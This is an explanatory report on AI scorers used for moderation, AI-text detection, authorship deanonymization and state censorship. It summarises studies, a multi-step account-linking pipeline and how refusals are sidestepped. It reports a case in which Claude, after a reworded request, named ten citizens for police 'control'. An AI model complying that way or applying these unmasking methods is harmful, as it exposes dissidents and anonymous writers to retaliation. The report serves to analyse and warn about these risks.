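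Anyone using a toxicity classifier would need to choose a threshold for each language. With one threshold for all languages, an ordinary classifier flagged 57.8% of the harmless Portuguese texts and missed 24.6% of the implicit hate. In French, it flagged 41.9% of the harmless texts and missed 54.3% of the implicit hate.

Small tests can also make a system look unfair when it isn't. If a scorer had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, and someone tested it on 100 texts per language, the highest and lowest measured error rates would differ by about 9 percentage points on average by chance.

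### Who writes the rules?

Supporters of models that score text against a written policy argue that written rules make moderation easier to inspect and correct. A user of Perspective who disagrees with its definition of toxicity can only move the threshold. An operator of gpt-oss-safeguard can read the policy and the model's reasoning, then rewrite the sentence in the policy that caused a bad decision. Chance and Chang's results partly support this argument. WildGuard and LlamaGuard 3, the two systems whose policies they couldn't change through the prompt, were among the hardest to inspect.

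But a model given a readable rule may not follow it. Chance and Chang found that adding definitions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. The models repeated the new vocabulary even when they reached the opposite verdict. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented material that doesn't reflect the policy the model was given. People have to test a scorer on examples to find out which rule it applies, just as they would with an older classifier.

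Critics worry that the same flexibility lets any operator enforce any rule immediately. OpenAI presents it as an advantage that developers can "apply any policy, including ones they write themselves". "Flag posts that contain slurs" and "flag posts that criticise the mayor" go into the same part of the prompt, and there is no technical difference between them. The rule about the mayor may even be easier to apply, because it needs no exemption for victims who quote an insult and no guess about the author's identity. Anyone can download gpt-oss-safeguard and run it on their own computers, so operators don't have to show their policies to OpenAI or anyone else.

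Both sides describe the same feature, but the risk is more certain than the benefit. Anyone who downloads the model can enforce their own rule, whereas the public can inspect the rules only if the operator publishes them and uses the published version. A town could publish a ban on slurs and secretly add a second rule against criticism of the mayor. If the flood post then disappeared, its author couldn't tell which rule the town had applied.

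## Can a model tell who wrote a text?

Authorship has a right answer that doesn't depend on anyone's values, but the person who knows it often has a reason to keep quiet. "Who wrote this?" can also mean several different tasks:

- *AI-text detection* asks whether a person or a machine wrote the text.
- *Model attribution* asks which machine wrote it.
- *Authorship verification* asks whether two texts have the same author, such as the flood post and a signed letter to the local paper.
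- *Closed-set attribution* asks which of several candidates wrote it, such as the six people who have complained to the council about drains.
- *Open-world attribution* asks for a name without giving any candidates.

A random guess among six candidates is right one time in six, as long as the author is one of them. Without a list of candidates, a random guess is almost never right, and a model that can't search can only name people who appeared in its training data.

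The best-known early study is Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace's 1964 book on the *Federalist Papers*, a series of essays from 1787 and 1788 supporting the US Constitution. The essays were published under a shared pseudonym, and both Alexander Hamilton and James Madison had a claim to twelve of them. Mosteller and Wallace counted common words such as "upon", which Hamilton used about three times per thousand words and Madison hardly ever. They combined the counts using Bayes' rule, and the odds favoured Madison for all twelve. Counting features of style is called *stylometry*. It works because people choose small words without much thought and use them at similar rates whatever the subject. Later researchers added features such as punctuation and sentence length, and trained neural networks to recognise an author's style. These methods need samples of each candidate's writing, as does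 likelihood scoring with one model per author. A large language model may have already seen the samples during training.

### Human or machine?

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on AI-text detection, model attribution and open-world attribution. The model received one text and a prompt, with no web access, list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing.

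The detection test used 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, including student essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. The model was prompted to list its evidence and then estimate, from 0 to 1, how much of the prose came from AI. A text counted as AI-written if the estimate was 0.5 or above. Pangram 4.1, in the last row, is a commercial detector trained for this task.

| Detector | AI-written texts caught | English human texts wrongly flagged |
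|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.9% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.6% | 0.10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.3% | 0.01% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 93.4% | 2.15% |
| Pangram 4.1 | 96.7% | 0.00% |

One of the authors works for Pangram's maker, but the finding that general models match its product hardly favours the company.

The 0.01% for Gemini 4 Carbon is a single document out of 9,687. With so few errors, the true rate could be as high as about 0.06%. Even that would be a large improvement on the detectors of 2023, when Liang and colleagues found that detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers. A student with a limited vocabulary could easily have faced a false accusation of cheating.

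Desai and colleagues don't report a separate error rate for non-native writers, but their data includes 657 essays by people learning English. If all of these were among the 9,687 documents, as seems likely, Carbon wrongly flagged at most one of them. This is encouraging, but the essays are public, so the model may have seen them in training.

The false-positive rates were measured only on English texts. Desai and colleagues left out other languages because some of those texts might have been machine-translated, which would make the label "human" doubtful. That is sensible, but it means the 0.01% rate shouldn't be quoted for an essay in Arabic or Polish.

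The rate may also be higher on new text. When Desai and colleagues ran the detectors on 812 recent news articles that Pangram had classified as human-written, the leading models flagged between 0.5% and 5% of them, and DeepSeek flagged 21%. Some of those flags could be correct, since nobody knows for certain who wrote the articles.

Text that a person drafted and an AI polished is harder to classify. The three leading general models in the table detected AI prose in only 81–83% of these texts. Some of the misses are understandable, because the lightest edits in one dataset changed about 2% of the words. A school that uses a detector would have to decide whether such light editing counts as AI writing.

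The models' explanations don't reliably describe how they reached their verdicts. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 argued that a date showed the text was too old for AI to have written. But when the researchers changed every year mentioned in 190 documents to 2026, at most four of its verdicts on the prose changed, as happened when they reran the unaltered text.

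### Which machine?

In a test of model attribution, 34 models from 11 companies wrote 2,542 stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for only 35% of the rest. It could rarely name the exact model, and did so for only one of the 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

Fable 5.2 and two other strong models attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. Fable usually recognised the two Kimi versions before K3, however. Desai and colleagues suggest that the newer models learned Claude's style by training on its output, a practice called *distillation*. US agencies have reported that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude. Both models were also closest to Claude in a separate count of common words and punctuation, so the detectors were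 probably responding to a real similarity.

Fable 5.2 recognised nearly every text that Claude had written, but it was right only 51% of the time when it named Anthropic, because it also named Anthropic for texts that Claude hadn't written. Similarly, a scorer that always recognises a columnist's writing may also attribute her imitators' writing to her.

### Naming a person from a single text

The most surprising results are for open-world attribution. Desai and colleagues used private or very recent texts so that the models could not have memorised who wrote them.

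The largest set was 15,136 peer reviews written for ICML 2020, a major machine-learning conference. The reviewers were anonymous, and neither their names nor their reviews ever became public. One of the researchers, Hal Daumé III, had access because he had helped run the conference. He did that part of the study himself, with approval from an ethics board, and did not share the reviews with his co-authors.

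The table gives the share of texts for which each model named the right author.

| Texts | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews (15,136) | 55.5% | 48.8% | 5.4% |
| Other private reviews (398) | 56.0% | 41.2% | 2.5% |
| New language-research papers (120) | 46.2% | 34.7% | 7.6% |
| New stories (206) | 32.0% | 19.9% | 2.4% |
| New Reddit comments (1,258) | 31.1% | 16.8% | 5.3% |
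| New public reviews (1,559) | 21.4% | 15.2% | 5.7% |

For papers, naming any co-author counted as correct. The figure for public reviews is low partly because Pangram classified about half of them as AI-written. Among the others, Fable 5.2 named 39% of the reviewers.

The researchers also gave Fable 5.2 the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers and told it to choose from it. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, its accuracy rose from 55% to 76%. Some reviewers had kept their names off the list, so the highest possible score was 84%. Fable 5.2 therefore identified the right reviewer for about nine in ten of the reviews whose writers were on the list.

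The 31% result covers Reddit comments with at least 200 words of the user's own text, from 32 communities chosen for long posts, and active users contributed more of them. It therefore doesn't apply to all Reddit comments. Fable 5.2 named 26% of the 860 users at least once. It gave only usernames, so someone would still have to find out who owned each account.

### Whom does the model recognise?

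The best predictor of success was how familiar the model was with the writer. In separate conversations, Desai and colleagues gave each model only a name or username and asked it to rate how well it knew that person from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3, but none of those by people it rated 0. On Reddit, Opus 5.5's ratings predicted which accounts it could identify with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for how much the user had posted in the past year.

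How familiar a model is with a writer probably depends on how much of their writing was in the training text. Fable 5.2 named the author of 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 recent posts in the same community, but 13% of comments by users with 1 to 50. It recognised all 34 stories by writers whose books had at least 10,000 ratings on Goodreads, a book-review site, and only 4% of stories by writers with no profile there.

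Longer reasoning improved accuracy most for Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated a little familiar. Accuracy for these accounts rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest, but there were only 19 of them, so the size of the gain is uncertain. For accounts the model rated very familiar, accuracy was already close to 90% and barely changed.

Fable 5.2 also did better on longer stories, naming the author of 14% of those under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000 words. The shortest story had 181 words, about ten times as many as the flood post, so these results don't show whether a model could identify the author of a text as short as that post.

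Fable 5.2 named 80% of the public reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of those who did not. Only 106 of the 1,559 reviews contained such a citation, so self-citation can't explain most of the successes.

A model might also guess the author from the subject, since few people work on some problems. To test this, the researchers asked Opus 5.5 to name two people who worked on the topic of each of 34 new papers. It named an author for 12% of the papers when given five keywords, and for 53% when given the title and abstract. When it read the full text and was asked who wrote it, it named an author for 76%. For public reviews, Opus named the reviewer 2% of the time when told only which paper was under review, and 28% of the time when it read the review.

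So the model gets more from the text than its topic, but not all of the extra information is style. Fable 5.2's explanations were more often correct when they mentioned technical reasoning or earlier research. In one case, the model named a reviewer from clues that a careful colleague might also have noticed: his description of himself as a wellbeing researcher, his view of a particular economic debate and his British spelling.

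### Unknown writers and confident mistakes

Models were prompted to give their best answer even when unsure, and they nearly always did. Fable 5.2 declined to name anyone, or had its answer blocked, for only 6.9% of the documents. When the writer was unfamiliar to the model, it usually named someone else.

Repeating the question can reveal some of these guesses. Fable 5.2 was asked five times who wrote each of 1,240 Reddit comments. It gave the same name all five times for 404 comments, and was right about 310 of them (77%). It was wrong all five times for 63% of the 1,240 comments, but in those cases the name usually changed at least once.

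The model's stated confidence is a better guide to whether an answer is right. Across the public texts, Fable 5.2 stated a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right, compared with about 7% of the rest. Its average confidence was 17% and its accuracy was 27%, so it was underconfident, which is unusual for a scorer.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, by contrast, was overconfident. Its average confidence was 43%, but it was right only 5% of the time. It stated at least 25% confidence for 72% of its answers, and only 7% of those were right. A user who read about Fable's results and tried the same prompt on this cheaper model would get mostly wrong names, many of them stated with confidence.

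### Searching for the author

A model can also search for authors it hasn't memorized. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this in two ways in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, using whole account histories instead of single texts.

In the first test, an AI agent with web search tried to identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. All had linked to their LinkedIn pages, so the researchers knew who they were. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. From these summaries, the agent found the right person in 226 cases, named the wrong person in 25 and gave no answer in most of the rest. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

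The second test matched accounts on one site with profiles on another, in four steps:

1. A model summarises each person's posts or profile, including details such as their job, city and interests.
2. A search program converts the summaries into lists of numbers and finds the candidates closest to the person in question.
3. A model picks the most likely candidate or declines to choose, and a stronger model checks the match.
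4. The system keeps only the matches above a confidence cut-off.

Lermen and colleagues tried to find the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News users. At a cut-off where 99% of accepted matches were right, the system found 45% of them. The second step alone found 4%, and an older method that compared fixed attributes such as employers and programming languages found 0.1%.

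The more people reveal, the easier they are to match. In another test, the system linked Reddit users' comments in a general film community to their comments in specialist ones, using only their opinions of films. When 90% of accepted matches had to be correct, it matched 3% of users who mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who mentioned ten or more.

These figures probably overstate the danger to people who are careful. Someone who links a forum account to their LinkedIn page isn't trying to hide, and may reveal more in their posts. In these tests, every person also had a matching account among the candidates, whereas in reality many people have none. To allow for this, Lermen and colleagues give a formula for precision. If π is the share of people who have a match, then

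precision = πh / (πh + πw + (1 − π)f).

Here h is the share of people with a match whom the system matches correctly, w is the share of them it matches to the wrong account, and f is the share of people without a match whom it matches to any account. Suppose h is 45% and both w and f are 0.5%. If everyone has a match, precision is 99%. If only 1% do, precision falls to 47%.

Lermen and colleagues report that a version of their system could still find 9% of matches at 90% precision if only one person in 10,000 had a match. That claim needs more evidence. To reach that precision, the system could wrongly match at most about one in a million of the people without a match, but the test included only 5,000 such people. Even if the system wrongly matched none of them, its true rate of wrong matches could be as high as 0.06%, which would put precision under 2%.

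*Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) combines a language model with traditional stylometry. Its agent calculates features of two English news articles, such as average sentence length, punctuation and the number of different words. It then gives these figures to GPT-4.1 and asks how likely the articles are to have the same author. When GPT-4.1 compared a few articles without the figures, it repeatedly labelled their styles as different.

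Given 500 articles by one suspect, the agent scored 0.83 at picking out that person's other articles, where guessing would score about 0.5. With three suspects, the score fell to 0.60. When the agent had no suspects and had to search the web for candidates, it identified nobody. Giving it a database of journalists' earlier articles helped, but its top three guesses included the right author only 16% of the time. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and the newer models that Desai and colleagues tested are far better at identifying authors without any tools.

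### Can writers protect themselves?

The obvious way to hide who wrote a text is to have an AI rewrite it. Desai and colleagues asked Gemini 4 Argon to make the author's style harder to identify while keeping the meaning. The table shows how often Opus 5.5 named the right author before and after rewriting, averaged over two rewrites.

| Texts | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Private reviews | 41.2% | 15.6% |
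| Public reviews | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Reddit comments | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Stories | 20.1% | 16.4% |
| Papers | 34.7% | 31.4% |

Rewriting changes the style but leaves most of the content, which is probably why it did so little to hide who wrote the papers. It also gave well-known writers little protection. Of 34 stories by writers very familiar to Opus 5.5, the model identified 32 before rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards. The researchers did not test rewritten texts on Fable 5.2, which would probably have identified more of them.

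Zhang and Zhang hid authorship more effectively by telling the rewriting model which features had revealed the author. With a single suspect, their identification agent scored 0.83 on the original articles, 0.76 after ordinary paraphrasing and 0.56, close to guessing, after guided rewriting. With no suspects, the agent included the real author in its top three guesses 16% of the time for the original articles, 3.5% after paraphrasing and 1.2% after guided rewriting. But the same agent supplied the list of features and then tried to identify the author, so a different attacker might rely on features that the rewriting left in place.

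Rewriting posts one at a time may not protect an account with many posts, because small traces of style add up, according to *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer, 2026). The paper cites a 2024 study of unaltered Reddit comments in which a program's top eight guesses included the right author 2% of the time when it had one comment and 93% of the time when it had 16. Ma and colleagues' method generates several versions of every post, then chooses versions for all the posts together, so that two halves of an account's history look less like each other and more like other people's writing. They report that this makes accounts harder to link than rewriting each post separately.

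Deleting old posts does not remove what existing models have learned from them. It could still help against a system that has to collect the posts first, like the one Lermen and colleagues built, if nobody has kept a copy. It might also keep the posts out of future training data.

Companies could train their models to refuse to identify authors. At present, refusals depend heavily on how someone accesses the model. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, but for only 14 through the API, the interface for software developers. Its most common reason for refusing was that naming the wrong person could cause harm.

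Refusals are also easy to get around. Zhang and Zhang found that GPT-4.1 usually rejected a direct request to "deanonymize" an author but would often compare an article's style with that of known authors. The system that Lermen and colleagues built divides the work into summarising, searching and ranking, each of which looks harmless by itself. A company also can't make a model refuse once someone has downloaded it and can retrain it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only downloadable model tested on naming people, was very bad at it, but better ones will probably follow.

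### What is a name worth as evidence?

Suppose a clerk in the mayor's office pastes the flood post into Fable 5.2. The output names Ruth Hale, a retired engineer who has blogged about drainage for ten years, with a stated confidence of 30%. The clerk has read that such answers are right 87% of the time and concludes that Hale almost certainly wrote the post.

That conclusion would be wrong, even apart from the post's length. The 87% comes from a collection of texts whose authors were often published writers or active Reddit users. For every thousand of those texts, Fable 5.2 gave about 217 correct names and 34 wrong ones at that level of confidence. If it recognised only a tenth as many of the people who post on the town's message board, and made wrong guesses at the same rate, it would give about 22 correct names and 34 wrong ones, so a name would be right 39% of the time.

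A model can't name a resident it has no information about. If such a resident writes about drains, the model is likely to suggest someone known for writing about drains instead. Hale could be wrongly suspected because she has criticised the council under her own name.

A list of suspects doesn't necessarily help. If the clerk tells the model to choose among six people who have complained, it will probably choose one even if none of them wrote the post. In the ICML test with the reviewer list, the list omitted the real author for about 16% of the reviews, so any name the model chose for those was wrong.

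A convincing explanation is not much better as evidence of who wrote a text. Desai and colleagues took four models' explanations for their guesses about who wrote ICML reviews and extracted the factual claims, such as what a named researcher had published. They had Gemini 4 Argon check these claims by web search. About 96% of the claims it could assess were true, but the same models named the right reviewer between 5% and 49% of the time. Someone other than Hale may have written the post even if Hale has written about flood relief, uses short sentences and dislikes the mayor.

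Someone could also frame her by imitating her writing. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a username and a community, and asked it to write two comments in that user's style. They tested 166 accounts that were very familiar to the model and that it had identified from real comments. Opus attributed at least one of its own imitations to the target in 74 cases (45%). They did not test whether the imitations would fool people or other models, but an investigator who relied on Opus would have blamed the wrong person in those 74 cases.

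A name from a model is therefore at most a lead. It may justify looking for other kinds of evidence, such as a login record or a saved draft, but asking the same model again adds little. Before giving the name any weight, an investigator would need to know how often the model is wrong about short posts by people like the town's residents, including those who have published nothing, and nobody has published that figure.

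A name can do harm even when it is treated only as a lead. Hale can't easily prove that she didn't write an anonymous post, and the police might search her computer or her neighbours might stop speaking to her before anyone checks. Fable 5.2 named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in 0.3% of its answers, which would be 3,000 wrong names in a million posts. If the name is right, the author may lose a job or face retaliation for a true accusation. A government looking for its critics may not care much whether the name is right, since punishing the wrong person can also frighten others into silence.

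## How do states use these scorers to find dissident writing?

A government can search for its critics by using a scorer much as a town's moderators would, but with a different criterion in the prompt. Most of the published evidence is about China, where the law requires platforms to censor their users and an industry has developed to help them. Anthropic has also described cases in Iran and the Persian Gulf.

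### What a scorer adds to a list of banned words

Keyword filters in China were already fairly sophisticated before language models. Batke and Edelson's *Service-Level Censorship* quotes a worker at a major search engine who said that "concentration camp" is not sensitive by itself but becomes sensitive next to "Xinjiang", the home region of most of China's Uyghurs. Users evaded the filters by replacing sensitive words with ones that sounded similar. In Mandarin, for example, a phrase meaning "totally rotten" sounds like the word for "government". As late as 2015, posts disguised this way stayed online three times as long as similar undisguised posts. By 2021 Baidu and Tencent were checking for such substitutes, so the trick had largely stopped working.

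Allusion is harder to catch with a list of keywords. Suppose someone on the town's message board writes, "Lovely new pool at the mayor's house. At least one family did well out of the flood." A filter for "Dunn", "crook" and "pocketed" would miss it. A language model could recognise the accusation, especially if the prompt mentioned the missing relief money.

It is unclear how reliably models do this with real political satire. Baidu's moderation system leaves satire and coded speech to human reviewers, and scorers have trouble with implied hate. A scorer's other advantages are easier to establish.

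A scorer can rank posts so that reviewers read the most sensitive ones first. The search-engine worker said that frontline reviewers each inspect more than 10,000 items a day. Suppose a platform gets 100 million posts a day, 0.1% of which criticise the government, and its scorer flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. It would flag about 1.09 million posts a day, which 109 reviewers could check at 10,000 posts each. Reading every post would take 10,000 reviewers. If the platform deleted every flagged post without checking, it would remove 999,000 posts a day that don't criticise the government.

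An official can also give a scorer a new target by adding a sentence to its prompt. After a flood, for example, they could add "posts that blame the city for the drains" and have results the same afternoon. The same instruction can work on posts in several languages, though not equally well.

Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, said a model trained on such instructions would "significantly improve the efficiency and granularity" of state censorship, according to the news site Global Voices. This is a prediction, and nobody has published measurements comparing such a model with the older filters.

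### Who runs the scorers in China?

Private companies do most of the censoring. The government can hold a platform liable for an illegal post even if it did not know the post was illegal, and it rarely provides a full list of what to remove. Batke and Edelson point out that a full list would give platforms an excuse for missing anything that wasn't on it. Without a list, a cautious platform removes any post that seems close to illegal.

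But platforms also lose money when they delete posts that people want to read. Batke and Edelson cite a researcher who examined censored posts and company chat logs from Weibo, a large social network, and found that platforms disobey some government orders for this reason. So false positives can lose a platform money even if the government doesn't mind them. The authorities don't fully trust the platforms, and in 2020 the internet regulator hired a research institute to build a system that would post illegal material on commercial platforms and test how they responded.

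Smaller companies can buy censorship systems from larger ones. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), describes systems sold by Tencent and Baidu. Tencent's system gives users risk scores based on their behaviour and increases the penalties for repeated violations. Baidu's system compares a probability with a threshold and blocks a post, slows its spread or puts it in a queue. Much of this description comes from the companies, which have a reason to make their products sound effective.

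Human reviewers still work alongside the software. Ryan and colleagues examined more than 100 job advertisements for content reviewers and found employers asking for "political acumen" and a sense of which stories might become sensitive. The most common salary for junior reviewers was between about $420 and $840 a month. Many of these jobs also involve reporting new slang and the software's mistakes to engineers, which helps automate the reviewers' own work.

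Other contractors sell "public-opinion monitoring", which means tracking what people write online and warning clients about trouble. The China Media Project (2025) traces the industry to a 2007 scandal in Shanxi province, where parents searching for missing children exposed brick kilns that held more than 400 people in slave-like conditions. Online anger spread faster than officials could contain it. By 2013, local governments made up 57% of the industry's clients.

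Some of these contractors' work has become public:

- ChinaFile's *Message Control* describes a firm called Warming High-Tech, which tracked mentions of Li Wenliang, the doctor whom police had punished for "spreading rumors" about Covid, and began drafting a special report within hours of his death in February 2020.
- SentinelLABS's *Censorship as a Service* analyses leaked work logs from TopSec, a security company that provided special monitoring for a state-owned enterprise during a corruption scandal.

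The German Marshall Fund (2026) concludes that for-profit firms are now built into China's censorship, surveillance and propaganda. This work didn't require language models at first, but the firms had customers and reporting routines that a scorer could easily fit into.

### The dataset on an open server

In March 2025 the China Media Project described a dataset that Marc Hofer, who writes the NetAskari newsletter, had found on an unsecured server in China. Global Voices reports that it contains 133,000 items and takes up 300 gigabytes. Each article comes with the same instructions, which address a language model as a "meticulous and serious data annotator for public sentiment management" and tell it to choose one of 38 categories for the article.

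The three highest-priority categories are military matters, "social developments" and "current affairs developments". Others include culture and sports. The stated goal in the instructions is to filter information for "public opinion monitoring services". When the China Media Project gave Baidu's chatbot the instructions and an article, the chatbot returned one of the listed categories in a format that other software could read.

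This is good evidence that someone had prepared to use a language model to sort a large amount of text for public-opinion monitoring. The articles date from roughly February to December 2024, so the work was recent when Hofer found it.

The dataset's ownership is less certain. The China Media Project links the server to Baidu but could not confirm that the dataset came from the company, although it later refers to "Baidu's dataset". It also could not establish whether a company or a regulator chose the categories. The labels might have gone straight into a monitoring service or been used to train another model.

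The categories sort articles by subject, so a high-priority label doesn't show that an article is dissident. Picking out the critical articles would take another step. The China Media Project, which examined only a small part of the data, found one article advising families whose relatives Shanghai police had detained without charge. But the military material included a bulletin about goodwill between Chinese and Indian soldiers, which matched the official position.

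Some categories also overlap. Articles about officials sentenced for corruption appeared under both social developments and current affairs. If the flood post were about a Chinese mayor, it could go into either category and would get the highest priority in both. A post praising the mayor's flood relief might get the same label.

### Cases from Anthropic's records

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives a closer view of scorers in use. It is the company's own account of what it calls its "most notable and novel" cases, and outsiders can't inspect the records behind it. *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, 2026) analyses these cases for the Citizen Lab, which researches digital threats to civil society. According to a Chinese-language summary, *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026), the analysis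 cautions that the cases reflect only what one company could detect in a short period.

Four of the cases involve scoring or labelling people's writing. The last column gives Anthropic's confidence in who was responsible, where it states one.

| Operation | What it did | Who ran it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefings for Chinese officials | Scored 15 to 30 or more articles a day for political sensitivity | A contractor with government clients | Medium |
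| Chinese "stability maintenance" | Produced guidance naming 10 private citizens for "control" | A user linked to the police | Not stated |
| Profiling in Iran and the Gulf | Labelled posts in batches of about 25 | The surveillance firm S2T, or someone acting for it | Not stated |
| Iranian monitoring | Analysed 155,216 tweets and named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts | A unit associated with paramilitary domestic security agencies | High |

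The contractor in the first case used a model to do an analyst's routine work, not to cope with volume, since one person could read 15 to 30 articles in a morning. The model scored each item, replaced "Taiwan government" with "Taiwan authorities", put phrases such as "human rights violations" in scare quotes and produced a finished government briefing. Some briefings recommended enforcement that only a state could carry out. Many of the articles came from major Western and Taiwanese news outlets, but the operation also monitored individual dissidents, students and labour activists.

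In the second case, the output was closer to a list of suspects. Anthropic describes the user as a police academy student in one place and a police academic in another. The user asked Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese state's term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused at first but complied after the user reworded the request. It assigned the ten citizens to categories such as stopping them from filing petitions, summoning them for questioning or watching their movements and communications. The names may have come from material the user supplied, in which case the model sorted known people rather than finding new ones.

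Anthropic links this user to two other operations. In one, a city's cyber police used Claude to monitor online opinion, query a government surveillance database and send daily reports to supervisors. In the other, a local state security bureau wrote a manual on using AI for its briefings. The bureau also asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver.

S2T's apparent platform used Claude to get more detail about each author. For every batch of posts, Claude returned the writers' location, political leaning and demographic group, with a confidence rating for each finding. The six demographic groups included clerical, military and diaspora. Anthropic banned the account in June 2026, while the project was still a pilot, and found no evidence that S2T had used the later stages of its system on real targets.

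The confidence ratings deserve little trust unless someone has checked a sample of the labels against people's real views, and Anthropic gives no error rates for any of the four operations.

In the Iranian case, the unit used social-network analysis, which usually maps who interacts with whom, so some of the 39 accounts may have stood out as much for their connections as for what they wrote. The wider organisation claimed to have surveilled and profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. It recorded the information it collected in a shared system called Arman. A person's file there included their national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and a tab labelled "action".

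Reading 155,216 tweets would cost between about $2 and $80 at the April 2026 prices that Norman and colleagues paid, assuming about 100 tokens per tweet, or 15.5 million tokens in total. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying that AI makes state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target.

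Klein's view fits most of the cases, since the main targets were groups these governments have long pursued. But when investigations take less labor, governments can also target people who were once not worth an analyst's time. Anthropic describes a Chinese religious-affairs operation that had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office. That office used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month, on targets ranging from cardinals to private citizens.

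OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes users who wrote in the vocabulary of China's public security system and asked ChatGPT to propose a concept for a similar tool. The software would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", analyse them and send out risk alerts. ChatGPT gave general advice on storing and managing data, but no ideas for collecting it. OpenAI could not establish which institution the users worked for, and the request does not show that anyone built the software.

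### Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean

China's commercial models work poorly in the languages of some of the groups the government watches most closely. Ryan and colleagues attribute this to the small market. In a country of 1.4 billion people, Uyghurs number about 12 million, Tibetans and Mongolians about 6 million each, and ethnic Koreans 1.7 million, and some members of each group don't use its language. Companies therefore have little reason to build expensive models for these languages.

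The state is therefore paying for the work. In 2023 the education ministry set up a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing to develop language models in all four languages. Its stated aims include a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would monitor text, pictures and video, analyse their sentiment and give early warnings. Ryan and colleagues report that such systems are in development, with some already in testing.

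Their evidence comes largely from official websites and procurement notices, which describe aims and purchases but not how well the systems work. The systems may not work well, because open safety models do badly on implied hate even in Arabic, which has far more speakers and online text than Tibetan. A weak Tibetan scorer might miss most criticism of the government or flag many harmless posts about religion. Chinese companies still advertise for human reviewers who can read Tibetan and Uyghur.

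The laboratory also plans to collect posts from countries along the Belt and Road, China's foreign infrastructure programme. More than a million Uyghur speakers live in Central Asia and Turkey, where China's platform rules don't directly apply. In *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, Lopez and Ottinger (2026) describe a new Chinese law that, at least on paper, can hold anyone liable for undermining "ethnic unity", even foreigners abroad. They found few people asking what part AI will play in enforcing it.

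These systems might track travel as well as writing. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user, probably connected to a government body, who wanted help with a proposal for one such system. It would compare transport bookings with police records to give early warning of travel by "high-risk" people classed as Uyghur-related. OpenAI couldn't confirm that anyone had used such a system.

### Repression of critics abroad

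OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes what can happen to critics once officials have identified them. OpenAI banned an account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement, who had used ChatGPT mainly to edit progress reports on what the user called "cyber special operations", not to score text. According to the reports, the teams involved ran other AI models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, on their own computers for work that included monitoring and profiling, but OpenAI could not confirm this.

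According to the user, 300 people worked on these operations in one province, and other provinces had similar teams. OpenAI searched the internet for traces of what the reports described, and some of the claims matched what it found:

- The user described spreading a false story that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, complete with an obituary and photographs of a gravestone. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported exactly such a campaign in 2023.
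- The user described a website that published personal information about more than 20 dissidents. It had the same distinctive name as a site that OpenAI had connected to a Chinese influence operation in 2024.
- The user claimed that operators had provoked Hui Bo, a critic on X, into arguments and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. X had restricted his account by November 2025, and several accounts imitating his name and picture appeared in searches. OpenAI could not confirm that the complaints caused the restriction.

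Other claims have no outside support. The user wrote that operators had posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident, apparently in the United States, that their public statements had broken the law. In another report, a security official described sending a forged US county court document to a social media company to try to get content removed, though the attempt was never completed.

Much of the online activity had little effect. One unit recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them got over 300 shares or comments. An official who writes progress reports may exaggerate successes, which is another reason to treat the unconfirmed claims with care. But the user reported that some dissidents had posted less or given up, and harassment can have that effect without reaching a large audience.

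### From a score to a punishment

None of these sources follows a single text from a model's score to its author's punishment, so the process has to be pieced together from different cases. The evidence is weaker for its later stages.

| Step | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| The platform deletes or hides the text | Well documented |
| The platform reports the author to the authorities | Documented, but the scorer's part is unclear |
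| A model's output names people for police action | Documented by Anthropic |
| Police summon or arrest the author | Described by a police-linked user, with no known link to a score |
| Officials put pressure on relatives | Described by the same user and not confirmed |

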